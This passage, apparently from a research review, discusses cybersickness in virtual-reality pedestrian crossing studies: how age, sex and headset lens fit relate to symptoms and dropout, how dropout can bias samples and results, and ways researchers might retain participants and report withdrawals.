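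*Cybersickness and Its Severity Arising from Virtual Reality Content* reports that people over 30 had SSQ totals 254 per cent higher than younger people when they controlled the scene themselves, but that age made no such difference for other content. The older group also found the controls harder to use. This may explain part of the disagreement, because an older person who struggles with a joystick makes the view lurch unexpectedly. Few older people may therefore drop out of a crossing study that lets them walk, while many could drop out of one that gives them a hand controller. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning older people to walk or steer across the same street.

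### Women, men and the fit of the headset

Researchers disagree about whether women get sicker than men in virtual reality. MacArthur and colleagues reviewed papers on the subject and found that women were consistently more likely to withdraw because of sickness. In one experiment, which used a screen instead of a headset, 49 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men dropped out. The review may overstate the difference, because its search favoured papers that mention gender, and researchers may be more likely to mention gender when they notice a difference.

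Average sickness scores differ less consistently by sex. According to *Preregistered test of whether a virtual nose reduces cybersickness*, Saredakis and colleagues found no strong evidence for an effect of sex, and the paper's own experiment found no detectable difference either. MacArthur and colleagues describe an analysis by Peck and colleagues in which sickness rose less in studies with a larger share of women. That comparison is hard to interpret because studies with more women may have used gentler scenes.

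A study can report equal average sickness in men and women because more women dropped out. If the sickest women leave before they fill in the final questionnaire, the remaining women will have scores closer to the men's.

According to Stanney and colleagues, women vomit more often than men at sea, by about five to three. Vomiting does not depend on questionnaire answers, so they cite this difference against some researchers' suggestion that women are simply more willing to report feeling ill.

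One proposed explanation is that many headsets do not fit women. The lenses should sit directly in front of the pupils, but the HTC Vive can only match pupils 60.5 to 74.4 mm apart. This range excludes about 35 per cent of women and 16 per cent of men. The Vive Pro excludes about 40 per cent of women and 19 per cent of men, but the Oculus Quest excludes only 7 and 1 per cent. Several crossing studies have used the Vive or Vive Pro.

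Stanney and colleagues tested the idea with a 20-minute virtual rollercoaster. In their first experiment, 15 women had an average SSQ total of 52.1 straight afterwards, compared with 24.9 for 15 men. The headset did not fit five of the women, but it fitted all of the men. The team then recruited more people, including men whom the headset did not fit, and analysed 147 participants in all. They also asked about past motion sickness:

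| Average SSQ total after the ride | Little past motion sickness | More past motion sickness |
|---|---|---|
| Women, headset fitted | 28.9 | 40.3 |
| Women, headset did not fit | 46.9 | 53.5 |
| Men, headset fitted | 23.5 | 32.9 |
| Men, headset did not fit | 22.2 | 31.7 |

Among people the headset fitted, the difference between women and men was not statistically significant. Fit also helped predict how well people had recovered 45 to 60 minutes later, and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. Women with a poor fit and a history of motion sickness were the only group still clearly unwell after an hour. They also spent less time on the ride, 16 minutes on average, because some stopped early.

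The men's results count against this explanation, because men with a poor fit did not feel worse than men with a good one. Stanney and colleagues suggest that the women's fit was worse, since their pupils were 57.5 mm apart on average and the men's 58.9 mm. That 1.4 mm seems too small to explain a difference of more than 20 points. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people noticed a mismatch only when it reached about 6 mm, though a smaller one might still strain their eyes.

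A poor fit seems to matter for some women, but it probably does not explain the whole difference. Women with a good fit still scored 5 to 7 points higher than men with a good fit, though groups of about 20 people are too small to show whether that gap is real.

Unequal dropout changes who remains in the sample. If a study starts with 30 women and 30 men, and 49 per cent of the women and 18 per cent of the men leave, women will make up about 38 per cent of those who finish. This change alone has little effect on the average gap. If women needed gaps 0.5 s longer than men, an invented figure, the average would fall by only 0.06 s. The women who finish may also differ from the women who leave, and researchers cannot correct for that by giving the remaining women more weight.

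### What sickness may do to people who stay

People who feel slightly ill often carry on, and their discomfort could affect how they cross. Nausea might distract them from the traffic or slow their decisions, or they might take the first possible gap to finish sooner. Turning the head quickly can make symptoms worse, so they might look around less and miss a car outside the headset's field of view.

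These effects are plausible, but crossing studies have not established them. Researchers usually report sickness scores separately from behaviour, to check that the simulator was acceptable. Wiczorek and Protzak gave participants the SSQ before and after 10 to 20 minutes of training, then recorded how often they turned their heads in each trial. Comparing these scores with the head turns would show whether people with more symptoms looked around less, although people who dislike turning their heads may also differ in other ways.

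In the multi-lane eHMI experiment by Ye and colleagues, sickness scores rose slightly with time in the headset, but all stayed below 10. The participants were in their twenties, and such small changes probably had little influence on their decisions. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also describes repeated measurement, with the SSQ given after training and after each block of trials.

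A build-up of discomfort matters most when the conditions come in a fixed order. Suppose an eHMI makes people set off 0.5 s earlier, but growing discomfort slows everyone by 0.2 s in the second block. The measured benefit is 0.3 s if the eHMI always comes second and 0.7 s if it always comes first. Starting half of the participants with each condition gives the correct average of 0.5 s. Practice can hide this slowdown by making people bolder, so sickness may have an effect even when crossing times stay steady.

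Sickness and fatigue also limit how much data each person can provide. Kalatian and Farooq kept adult sessions to about 30 minutes because pilot participants grew tired after that. Halving the number of trials increases the random error in each person's average by about 41 per cent. Testing more people can offset this in the group average, but not in estimates of how one person's decisions vary.

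### Keeping more people in the study

Optional breaks may achieve little, since nearly all of Ramkhalawansingh and colleagues' drivers declined the break they were offered after every drive. In Delbes, Mascret and colleagues' (2022) *Validation of an immersive virtual reality device accepted by seniors*, 20 older adults had to rest for 10 minutes between conditions. Two such breaks take up a third of a one-hour session. Ten minutes may still be too short for someone who feels very ill, since most groups in Stanney and colleagues' experiment needed up to an hour to recover from the rollercoaster. A virtual street is far gentler, so researchers should ask people how they feel before restarting instead of relying on a fixed time.

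Researchers can also spread short sessions over several days so people can get used to the headset. But those who felt worst on the first day are the least likely to return, so participants could drop out between sessions instead of during them.

Letting people physically walk should also reduce sickness, but older people then need protection against falls. Delbes and colleagues used a harness on a ceiling rail, which allowed movement only in a straight line. Wiczorek and Protzak gave everyone a walking frame, including people who did not normally use one. Either measure could discourage participants from hurrying out of a car's path, and so change the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

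A CAVE removes the weight of the headset and the problem of fitting its lenses. It does not guarantee comfort, since the driving simulator that made 14 older people withdraw also used a large screen. Pala and colleagues also found that people cross differently in a CAVE than in a headset. If only the participants who felt ill in a headset switched to a CAVE, researchers could no longer separate the effect of the device from differences between the people.

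Fitting the lenses costs much less. Researchers can measure the distance between each participant's pupils and choose a headset with a wide enough range of lens spacing. Turning away everyone the headset does not fit would be a poor substitute, because an HTC Vive does not fit about a third of women.

The easiest remedy is better reporting. MacArthur and colleagues recommend that researchers state who dropped out, when and why. Some ethics rules require researchers to delete the data of people who withdraw, so researchers would need permission in advance to keep the trials those people completed. They could then compare dropouts with completers in the first block and use a measured difference in the bias formula instead of an assumed one.

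People who leave during training provide no trials, but researchers could learn something about them by having everyone judge a few gaps in traffic on an ordinary television before putting on the headset. Stanney and colleagues' control group watched the rollercoaster on a television for 20 minutes and reported few symptoms. Judging gaps on a television differs from crossing a virtual street, but it would show whether the people who later drop out were already more cautious.

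A study that recruited only students would misjudge how older people time their crossings and how much a faulty external display (eHMI) affects them. *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and Wang, 2026) tested people aged 18 to 35 and 64 to 77 in a CAVE. When the AV did not slow down, older people who decided to cross set off earlier than younger ones, which made up for their slower walking. Older people who waited for the AV to brake waited longer than younger ones. Both groups started sooner with an eHMI, but its failure affected mainly the younger group.

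A sample of older people may still be unrepresentative. Delbes and colleagues accepted only people without neurological, balance, heart, lung or orthopaedic disorders, which excludes many people in their late sixties. Wiczorek and Protzak describe their participants as healthy. They analysed 23 people in the virtual experiment but do not say how many they recruited, so readers cannot tell whether anyone had to stop.
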